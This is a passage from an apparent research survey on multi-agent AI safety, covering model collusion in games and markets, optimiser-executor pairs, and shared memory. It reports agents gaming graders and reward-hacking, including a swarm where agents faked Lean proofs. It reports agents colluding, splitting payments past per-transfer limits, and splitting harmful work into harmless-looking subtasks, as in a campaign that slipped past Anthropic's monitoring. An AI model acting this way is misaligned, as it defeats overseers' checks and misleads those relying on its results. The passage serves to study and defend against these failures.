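| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 81% / 83% |

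Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% in all the larger models. It had much less effect on three of the four smallest, which still accepted between 55% and 100% of the time. Even with the warning about penalties, those three accepted the tools in roughly a third to two thirds of cases.

The two models that had refused the secret capability accepted it when it was described in neutral wording. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same dependence on wording. This dependence matters more in practice than the high acceptance rates, because anyone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair. A tester who tried only the standard offer would have passed Claude Sonnet 4.5 as safe.

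To test whether the models were just agreeing to whatever they were offered, Zeng and Rudzicz offered them harmless analysis and guidance tools in the same neutral wording. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted these at most 37% of the time, less often than they accepted the secret tools. But deference to the game's designer seems to explain part of the result. When the offer no longer came from the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B always refused it. Both still took the hint every time. An agent may reasonably assume that a tool from the designer is within the rules, especially in a game about bluffing.

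The study also repeated the test without the instruction to maximise survival and points. All eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, behaved as before. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. The instruction explains some of the willingness to collude in some models, but very little of it in most.

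A model can accept a tool for collusion without going on to collude. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an active alliance. Zeng and Rudzicz studied actual play separately, and only with four small open models, so their study doesn't show what GPT-4.1 or Claude would have done with the tools.

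The small models used the tools extensively. In Liar's Bar, a card game, players lay cards face down, state what they are, and risk elimination if the next player challenges a false claim. Partners with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98% without any tool, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. About three quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other, and four fifths revealed their cards. In Cleanup, where players harvest apples and must keep a shared river clean, players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring once a tool was active.

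The hint results are weaker evidence of emergent behaviour than the channel results. In Liar's Bar, agents that chose to receive the hints were told not to challenge their partners. Agents using the channel had to work out for themselves how to collude.

### Whether a written ban is enough

If a sentence about ethics can stop an agent from accepting a secret tool, a sentence forbidding collusion might also stop it from colluding in a market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sold two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than the other. The firms could not communicate directly, but each could see past prices, quantities and market shares.

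The setting replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the firms earn more if they divide the market. Each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the firms make in total. Each firm spends $40 a unit on its lower-cost product and $50 a unit on the other. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, the price of each product is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its lower-cost product, it makes 60 units, the price rises to $70, and it earns $1,800 a round.

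A firm could earn another $200 in one round by also selling 20 units in its rival's market. But if the rival then went back to competing permanently, the firm would lose $356 in every later round. Dividing the market is therefore stable at any discount factor above about 0.36, compared with 0.5 for two sellers in the Bertrand game. Lin and colleagues hid the length of the game from the agents so that they could not reason backwards from its end.

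Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond maximising long-run profit. In the second, their instructions included a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might monitor their decisions. In the third, a program with no language model watched the public record for signs such as high market concentration. It issued warnings and then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and could suspend a firm. Each round, both firms received a notice of their standing and how to improve it.

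They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level. Each condition had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The averages below for identical and mixed pairs are calculated from the results for the individual pairings.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
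| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, identical models | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average grade, mixed pairs | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. It seemed to help with two copies of Grok-4 Fast, whose grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the grade for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules lowered the grade in all six pairings. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones, so shared training does not explain the collusion, and using models from different companies would not have prevented it.

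Some of the high grades may not reflect coordination. The study cites earlier work showing that poor exploration by simpler learning programs can produce patterns that look like collusion. A firm that settles early on its better product and never properly tests the other would also receive a high grade. The ban wouldn't change that firm's behaviour if the firm didn't see itself as dividing a market.

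Fines also work on such a firm, because they make specialising unprofitable whatever the reason for it. With Lin and colleagues' numbers, dividing the market earns a firm an extra $356 a round, while a fine of 35% costs it $630. The fine therefore removes the advantage if the firm has at least a 56% chance of receiving it. The agents still kept returning to specialising. Of the 90 runs with enforced rules, 81 needed at least one warning or penalty, and the program imposed 427 fines in total.

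The comparison probably overstates how well enforcement works. The enforcement program punished high concentration and specialisation, which the grade also measures, so the firms could improve their grade by avoiding penalties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but part of that fall was the fines themselves. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in trial runs, while the ban was a single fixed text that repeated the instruction to maximise profit. Only the enforced rules gave the firms feedback every round, which might have helped even without fines.

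Although this ban failed, other written instructions may work. The ethical warning in the secret-tools study worked on the larger models, perhaps because they faced a single yes-or-no decision and were told what was wrong with it. A firm in a Cournot market instead makes a long series of production choices, none of which looks like joining a cartel. An enforcer avoids that difficulty by judging the pattern of choices, but must be able to see every firm's output and fine them all. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could do both because they ran the whole market and it contained only two firms.

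## Optimiser and executor pairs: when one agent plans and another acts

The agents in these markets were rivals, and each made its own decisions. Agents with the same owner often divide the work instead, so that one decides what to do and another does it. An optimiser is the agent in such a pair that proposes or revises a plan in order to raise a measured score. The executor carries out the plan and returns the result. They work in a loop:

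1. The optimiser writes a plan or a set of instructions.
2. The executor follows it, using the tools and accounts it has.
3. A grader scores the result.
4. The optimiser reads the score, usually along with a record of what the executor did, and revises the plan.

Engineers more often call an optimiser and executor pair a planner and an executor. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which a model writes the whole plan and a separate component carries it out step by step. Such a planner is an optimiser only if it gets a score back. Some designs come closer, such as the research system in *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026), where the executor reports back after reaching an answer and the planner can then revise its search plan.

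Few experiments have studied a pair that goes through all four steps. Most of the relevant evidence comes from planners that receive no score, agents that check each other's work, and single agents that respond to feedback. Those results suggest how an optimiser and an executor might behave together, but they are not direct tests of such a pair.

### A direct experiment

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had an optimiser model repeatedly revise an executor model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, and the optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In each round the executor tried ten tasks, and the optimiser read the answers and scores and proposed a new prompt. If the new prompt scored higher on the same ten tasks, the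 program tested it on 50 others and added it to a pool of candidates for later rounds.

The researchers deliberately used faulty scores. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded that answer. In another, simulated users described delusional ideas, and the grader rewarded agreement only when the user trusted AI uncritically. The last setting asked the model to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list possible flaws in its answer. Listing flaws tended to lower the score, because the grader read the list. Biddulph and Carroll also calculated a "true" score that measured what a developer would want.

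Optimisation generally increased reward hacking and lowered the true score. With the best prompt for each of the six kinds of hint, the executor gave the hinted answer 94% to 100% of the time. The faulty score for these prompts was 0.86 to 0.90, while the true score was only 0.38 to 0.40. Only the executor answered questions, and it never saw its scores.

It is less clear how much of this was emergent. In most runs, the optimiser was told to look for reward hacks, because the models had seemed reluctant to suggest them. Without that instruction, the optimisers still found the hints quickly, but in each of the other two settings only one run in nine reached a hacking rate above 60%.

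One safety advantage of the pair was that its strategy was written down. In the word-chain setting, a model given a specific definition of the hack removed the offending instructions from the prompts. Hacking fell from 47% to 25%, and the true score rose from 0.39 to 0.49. When the model had only a general definition of reward hacking, the rate was still 43%, but in the other settings the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

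In rare cases, a prompt led to hacking even though it did not describe the hack. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, one prompt gave the executor two instructions that a reviewer could have approved individually: never use a weak link, and always make the chain three words long. The executor typically produced a three-word chain with a weak link, without mentioning the weakness.

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) studied the same kind of loop under attack. The systems withstood manipulated queries fairly well but were much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback. Using scores that partly reflected safety reduced the risk.

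### Three permitted transfers

A pair can cross a limit that neither member appears to cross, for three reasons:

- **The plan's author never carries it out.** The optimiser only writes text, so limits on actions don't apply to it, while the executor may treat the plan as already approved.
- **The executor may see only a harmless part.** Its refusal training can respond only to what is in its context window.
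- **The score rewards whatever passed.** A blocked plan earns nothing and a plan that gets through earns points, so revision favours plans that the checks miss, even if the optimiser isn't trying to evade them.

Suppose a company limits transfers from an account to $1,000 a day, but its payment software checks each transfer against the limit separately. The pair's task is to pay a $3,000 bill, and its score is the share paid that day. The pair practises in a simulation that resets after every round.

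| Round | Plan | Check on each transfer | Score | Check on the day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One transfer of $3,000 | Blocks it | 0 | Blocks it |
| 2 | One transfer of $1,000 | Allows it | 1/3 | Allows it |
| 3 | Three transfers of $1,000 | Allows all three | 1 | Allows one, blocks two |

In round 3, the pair sends three times the intended maximum. The optimiser has moved no money, and the executor has made three transfers that the software allowed.

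A cumulative check catches this, as it would have caught the ten purchasing agents' orders. Before allowing a transfer of amount a, the software adds it to S, the total already sent that day, and requires

S + a ≤ 1,000

The first transfer passes because 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. The next one would bring the total to 2,000, so the software blocks it. S has to include transfers by every agent on the account, because if each agent had a separate total, three executors could still send $1,000 each. The check works even if nobody knows what the agents intended. A similar check is harder to build for other kinds of harm, because the harmfulness of twenty edits to a program can't be added up the way money can.

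### When the planner passes a request on

*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a harmful request reaches the executor through a planner. The study used small models and 30 harmful scenarios, each worded either openly or as routine office work. The executors had no tools, so the results measure willingness to comply rather than damage.

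In one pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned and GPT-4o-mini executed. When the planner refused an openly harmful request, the executor complied in 6% of cases. When the planner wrote out steps for a disguised request, the executor complied in 79% of cases, compared with 64% when it received the disguised requests directly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the planner provides protection by refusing requests, but not by rewriting them. The first conclusion is well supported. The increase from 64% to 79% is weaker evidence for the second, because the planner probably wrote steps for the requests that looked least harmful, and the executor might have accepted those anyway.

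The executor's instructions stated that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. When Liu and colleagues instead told the executor to evaluate the task independently, compliance with disguised requests fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for a DeepSeek model. Just removing the claim of approval didn't reliably help. With a neutral instruction, compliance rose to 70% for GPT-4o-mini and fell to 47% for the DeepSeek model.

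Compliance also depended on which planner and executor were paired. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 9% of open requests sent to it directly, the lowest rate of the four executors. It complied with 39% of disguised requests when paired with a Claude planner and 76% when paired with a Gemini planner. Someone who tested the executors alone, using open requests, would have chosen Gemini 2.5 Flash as the safest. The exact rates are uncertain because other models judging the same outputs found compliance rates up to 28 percentage points lower.

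### When the executor sees only a part

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with several kinds of team on the same harmful requests from a malicious user. Some teams had an orchestrator and one executor. In others, the orchestrator divided the work between specialists that each had only some of the tools. The table gives results for GPT-4o. The columns for any harmful action also count runs in which the system did something harmful without finishing the task.

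| | Browser: task completed | Browser: any harmful action | Code: task completed | Code: any harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 24% | 9% | 13% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 58% | 26% | 50% |

Adding one executor made the system safer in the browser but more dangerous when writing code. The differences in harmful actions are too large to be chance, though the differences in completed tasks could be. Dividing the work between specialists increased harm in both settings. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to specialists receiving isolated instructions while no agent assesses the whole task. In the browser, the specialists did slightly better than the single agent on harmless tasks, so an ordinary performance test would have favoured the riskier design.

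Better safety training may compensate for much of this. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding tasks. But *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) identified 43 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently refused when working alone but consistently failed to refuse when carrying out an orchestrator's subtasks. The researchers picked these tasks for that contrast, so the count doesn't show how often it happens.

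Attackers have already exploited this weakness. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which Claude sub-agents then carried out. Dividing the work was the attackers' idea, so the behaviour was not emergent, but it got past Anthropic's monitoring, a safeguard already in commercial use.

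After a failure of this kind, an investigator needs both the plan and the record of what the executor did. An executor may depart from a good plan or faithfully carry out a bad one, and the final result doesn't show which happened (*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, 2026).

### Two agents with different targets

So far the executor has had no aim of its own. If it does have one, such as staying within a limit, the pair may settle on a result that neither agent was aiming for. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analyse a simple mathematical model of this. Two agents, W and U, take turns revising the same estimate, and each moves it part of the way towards its own target:

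wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηS_W(uₜ − a)

uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − ηS_U(wₜ₊₁ − b)

Here w is the estimate after W's turn and u is the estimate after U's turn. W's target is a, U's target is b, and η is the step size. S_W and S_U describe how strongly each agent corrects errors. They are generally matrices that depend on the examples in each agent's prompt, but they are ordinary numbers if the agents adjust a single quantity.

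If the targets differ, the estimate usually settles at a biased fixed point, where neither agent reaches its target. For a single quantity and very small steps, this point is the average of the two targets, weighted by how strongly each agent corrects:

(S_W × a + S_U × b) / (S_W + S_U)

Suppose W is an optimiser that aims to send $3,000 a day and U is an executor that aims for the limit of $1,000. The optimiser corrects three times as strongly as the executor, so S_W = 3 and S_U = 1. With η = 0.1, the optimiser closes 30% of the gap to its target on each turn and the executor closes 10%. They start from a plan to send $1,000.

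| Round | After the optimiser's turn | After the executor's turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 | $1,540 |
| 2 | $1,978 | $1,880 |
| 3 | $2,216 | $2,095 |
| Eventually | $2,622 | $2,459 |

With smaller steps, both figures approach (3 × 3,000 + 1 × 1,000) / 4 = $2,500, two and a half times the limit, even though the executor moves the plan back towards the limit on every turn. If the executor closed the whole gap on each turn (ηS_U = 1), the plan would return to $1,000 every time. A persistent optimiser can therefore keep the plan above the limit if the safeguard only argues for a lower figure, but not if the safeguard acts last and restores the limit in full.

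Cosentino and colleagues also consider a helper that changes its target each turn to suit the main agent. It can help the main agent reach its own target much faster than it would alone, even if the helper does not know that target in advance. An executor trained to be as helpful as possible may behave more like this helper than like an opponent, and would then not resist a bad plan.

The model leaves out most of what makes real agents difficult to predict. The proofs concern simplified one-layer models solving linear regression problems, and the tests with GPT-5-mini used the same kind of problem. The agents have no tools or grader, and neither can refuse. A real executor might accept every increase up to some point and then stop altogether, which the model's smooth corrections cannot represent. No one knows how to measure S_W for an instruction such as "pay the bill". The model shows how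 a compromise that nobody chose can arise, but it can't predict how far a real pair would drift.

### Feedback that pushes towards harm

A model can start reward hacking during a task without any further training. Alexander Pan and colleagues named this in-context reward hacking in 2024. They had GPT-4 revise tweets repeatedly to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another test, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the problem as a run in which the agent becomes more helpful but less safe than it was at the start.

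Wan and colleagues repeated the tests on four models, all from 2024 or earlier. In the tweet task, toxicity rose over the course of 55% of runs for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. By chance alone, it would rise in about half of runs. In simulated tasks with tools, the agents behaved unsafely in 22% to 33% of runs. Simulated tool errors seemed to make unsafe behaviour more common, but only up to a point. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10% of runs without errors, 32% when there could be up to two, and only 8% when there could be three, perhaps because it gave up.

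The researchers also made several agents compete, showing all of them the most engaging tweet after each round. Toxicity rose in 69% of runs for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5, which is no higher than when the same models worked alone. The researchers also tested a countermeasure in which GPT-4 first listed safety constraints for the task and then chose among several candidate tweets. With this change, toxicity rose in only 37% of runs.

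*COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect tests that they could not alter, and even the latest models sometimes changed correct programs to satisfy the tests. An optimiser is under the same kind of pressure each time it receives a score, and it can pass the resulting changes on to an executor that never saw the feedback.

Feedback can also make agents less likely to follow a rule when two of them check each other's work. Over ten episodes in *PROVE* (2026), each agent completes a task and then reviews its partner's work. The rule is to accept the work only after reading the full log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent following the rule must always reject the work. That agent is then told its verdict was wrong because the work was correct.

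*Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents that had begun to break a rule against accepting work without a log did so in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for fresh agents. But they truthfully told an auditor that the log had not arrived, and when warned that the work might be wrong, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 episodes. They may simply have learned that their partner was reliable, but the independent check that the rule was meant to provide was still lost.

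In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, researchers gave some agents an incentive to get deliberately faulty code through review. Six of the seven models submitted such code in 35% to 76% of attempts, while GPT-5 did so in at most 10%. Several models also chose fellow saboteurs as reviewers 29% to 39% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Because the researchers gave the agents a reason to submit faulty code, the preference for fellow saboteurs is better evidence of emergent coordination than the sabotage itself.

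### Whether one agent would do the same

This behaviour may not require a pair. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested single agents in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly banned splitting larger sums. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000. Once it had a transfer tool, under the same rules, it made two transfers of $1,000 without anyone suggesting it.

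With tools, Llama 3.1 broke or tried to break the rules on 63% of ordinary requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. Mistral 7B did so on none of the ordinary requests and 76% of the ambiguous ones. These figures include attempts to send too much in a single transfer, and Yu and colleagues don't report how often the agents split a payment. Both models are old, and Mistral also gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of its text-only answers, so the tools don't explain all of its violations.

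Current models also take shortcuts when they work alone. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave single coding agents hard problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answers, and nearly every model looked for them anyway. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiment, too, training the executor alone on the faulty scores taught it to hack, and it generally earned higher scores than the pair.

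A single agent can find a loophole, as the objection says, but dividing the work can make the loophole harder to notice. The agent that split the $2,000 had the ban, the request and both transfers in its context, so a monitor reading its record could have seen all of them. When several executors each make one transfer, no single record contains all of this information. The browser results fit this explanation, since harm increased when the orchestrator divided the work between specialists but not when it handed the plan to one executor. The coding results fit less well, because harm increased even with one executor.

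A proper solo baseline would let one agent revise its own plan, with the same feedback and number of attempts as the pair. Biddulph and Carroll's comparison doesn't do this, because training the executor alone took roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts as the pair. Hagag and colleagues used a single-agent baseline on the same tasks, but their teams received no score to improve.

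## Shared memory and the spread of unsafe behaviour

An executor receives a bad plan only if an optimiser gives it one, but when agents share a memory, a plan can outlast the agents that made it. One agent saves a method that scored well, and another, perhaps started days later by someone else, finds and uses it.

### How a method spreads through a store

The cycle has four steps:

1. An agent finishes a task and gets a high score.
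2. The agent, or the software around it, saves the method in a store that other agents read.
3. Another agent with a similar task searches the store and picks that method, often because of its score.
4. The second agent copies the method, scores well and saves its own version.

Developers want agents to learn from one another in this way, but the cycle works equally well for good algorithms and for tricks that fool the grader. *MemRL* (2026) describes an agent that learns from rewards which memories to reuse, and acknowledges that the agent is vulnerable to reward hacking if the program checking its work passes wrong answers. The paper also suggests that many agents could pool their memories, in which case one wrong answer that passed the check might mislead all of them.

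Suppose a company's agents process expense claims, and a program scores them by how many claims they close. On Monday, one agent has a claim with no receipt. It discovers that the form accepts a blank page, uses one to close the claim, and adds a note to the team's library: "If the receipt is missing, attach a placeholder." On Tuesday, a second agent reads the note and does the same with twelve claims. It might have refused a user's request to fake a receipt, but the note in its context window looks like company procedure. A filter doesn't flag the note. Read separately, Monday's record shows one odd claim and Tuesday's shows an agent following written guidance. Switching off the first agent doesn't help, because the note stays in the library.

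*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes such memory as "silently authoritative", meaning that agents reuse something left over from a passing interaction as if it were legitimate knowledge. It recommends explicit controls over what agents write to and retrieve from a store, how long entries last and when they are deleted.

### The arithmetic of selection

A small advantage in score can be enough for an unsafe method to take over a store. The figures here are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose agents copy entries in proportion to their scores. A safe method scores 0.6, an unsafe one scores 0.9, and the unsafe one starts as 1% of the store. If p is its share in one round, its share in the next is

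p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.6(1 − p))

The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to follow. They start at 1/99 and grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in each round, so after t rounds they are 1.5ᵗ/99.

| Round | Odds of the unsafe method | Its share of the store | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 21% | 0.66 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 57% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 6.63 | 87% | 0.86 |

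The unsafe method's share of the store passes half in round 12, although no agent prefers a method because it is unsafe. The average score rises throughout, so a manager who watched only the scores would think the team was improving.

An imperfect check can still stop this. If an auditor removes a fraction d of the unsafe entries in each round before anyone copies them, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5(1 − d), which is below 1 if d is more than one third. Catching half of the unsafe entries every round will eventually clear the store, while catching a quarter only delays the takeover from round 12 to round 40.

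Real agents don't copy strictly in proportion to score. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analyse a more realistic case, in which each agent reads k accepted submissions before writing its own. While hacks are rare, the chance that an agent sees one is about k times their share. Suppose it then copies the hack with probability θ, and without a hack in view it solves the task honestly with probability u. The share of hacks among accepted submissions then grows at each step by a factor of about

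kθ / u

If k = 5 and θ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.6 on easy tasks, where u = 0.8, and the hack dies out. On hard tasks, where u = 0.25, the factor is 2 and the hack spreads. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but hard tasks produce less honest work to displace the hacks.

This agrees with the experiments of Hu and colleagues. They built chains of coding agents in which the first agent had learned to cheat a faulty grader and each later agent learned from the previous agent's accepted work. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks over the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks several chains kept cheating after the original cheating agent had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one hack became more common at later steps, and agents justified it more often and more persuasively.

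### Memory that changes a single agent

An agent that reads its own old notes can go through the same cycle alone. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in unintended ways. They had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

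In a second experiment, the researchers wrote histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. They then gave the agents a new case where the shortcut would cause harm. One medical agent, whose history showed good ratings for reassurance, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the agents acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the experiment measures how a biased memory affects an agent, not how often such a memory would form.

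Shao and colleagues also watched such a memory form in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and came to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, so a developer who tested it at round 50 would have missed the problem.

But changes in an agent's behaviour over time are not always due to memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which examines whether routine work alone can make an agent's memory unsafe, warns against simply plotting violations over time. With one email agent, the trend came from changes in the emails it received. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same requests with and without memory and, in the refund example, by giving the agent ten test queries every ten rounds.

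Telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe actions in the second experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the best-documented case of cheating spreading through a shared library. The researchers had set out to study how agents collaborate, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

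The researchers gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared list of 71 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The statements ranged from simple problems to open conjectures. Each agent worked in an isolated environment but could use a public bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library. When the grader accepted a proof, the system automatically added the file to the library. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that any submission that bypassed verification would receive "zero credit".

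The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent, prover-theta, then found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved, and saved the flaw in its own memory for future runs. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents studied them and copied the method. Agents later also shared the method in direct messages. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

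Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the shares of agents that took each role.

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

The design favoured cheating because the first agent to submit an accepted proof got permanent credit for the problem, which then disappeared from the list. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the problem to an agent whose false proof had taken seconds. Clark reports that some agents gave up honest work and began cheating after this had happened to them repeatedly. One wrote that it needed to "accelerate my cheating speed now!"

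The other was that nobody enforced the ban. The only barrier was the flawed grader. Agents could see in the library that other agents' false proofs had passed without penalty, and one concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". The firms in the Cournot market had also largely ignored a written ban, but the agents writing proofs had evidence that theirs was not being enforced.

More agents reported the cheating than took part in it, but they didn't stop it. The agent prover-beta audited the library, warned three others privately and refused to prove anything more until someone restored the integrity of the contest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit, and several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes. Many of these complaints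 went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run.

This was probably not collusion. The cheating agents competed for credit, and much of the sharing happened because the system automatically published their work. They responded to one another, and together they made the results useless, but most of the cheating seems to have spread through imitation under competitive pressure.

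The exact shares come from a single run in which the agents influenced one another, so they matter less than the pattern. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. At least one whistleblower, prover-phi, guessed that the problems were a test of alignment, so some of the protests may have been a response to being tested. It is also unclear how many of the 14 cheats would have found the flaw alone.

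### What seeing a cheat does

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 coding agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Agents in a team could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, normally labelled accepted or rejected.

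When they worked alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In the teams, 94% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
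| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The first cheats therefore came from how the task described success, not from belonging to a team.

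Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A record of a rejected cheat contains a working method, which is useful to an agent whose honest solutions keep failing. Whether the record marks a cheat as accepted also matters, because agents often cited a teammate's accepted cheat as their reason for thinking it was allowed.

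The habit of cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. Vaid had agents go on to a second problem in the same conversation, with the second problem's record still empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started the first with an empty record. When a new agent continued from the first agent's notes alone, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. The notes had little effect, perhaps because they contained less usable code than the record did. In large networks, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

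Models also differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues showed agents examples of solutions that cheated on other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 52% of its submissions after three examples and 85% after ten, while Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15% to 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The examples came from a small open model, so a weak agent with access to a shared store can lead much stronger agents to cheat.

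Cheating can also distort how a team divides its work. Hu and colleagues found that orchestrators that did not cheat could still come to favour agents that did, presumably because those agents' work passes more often. Review by the coder or a separate agent reduced hacks in the finished work, but separate reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

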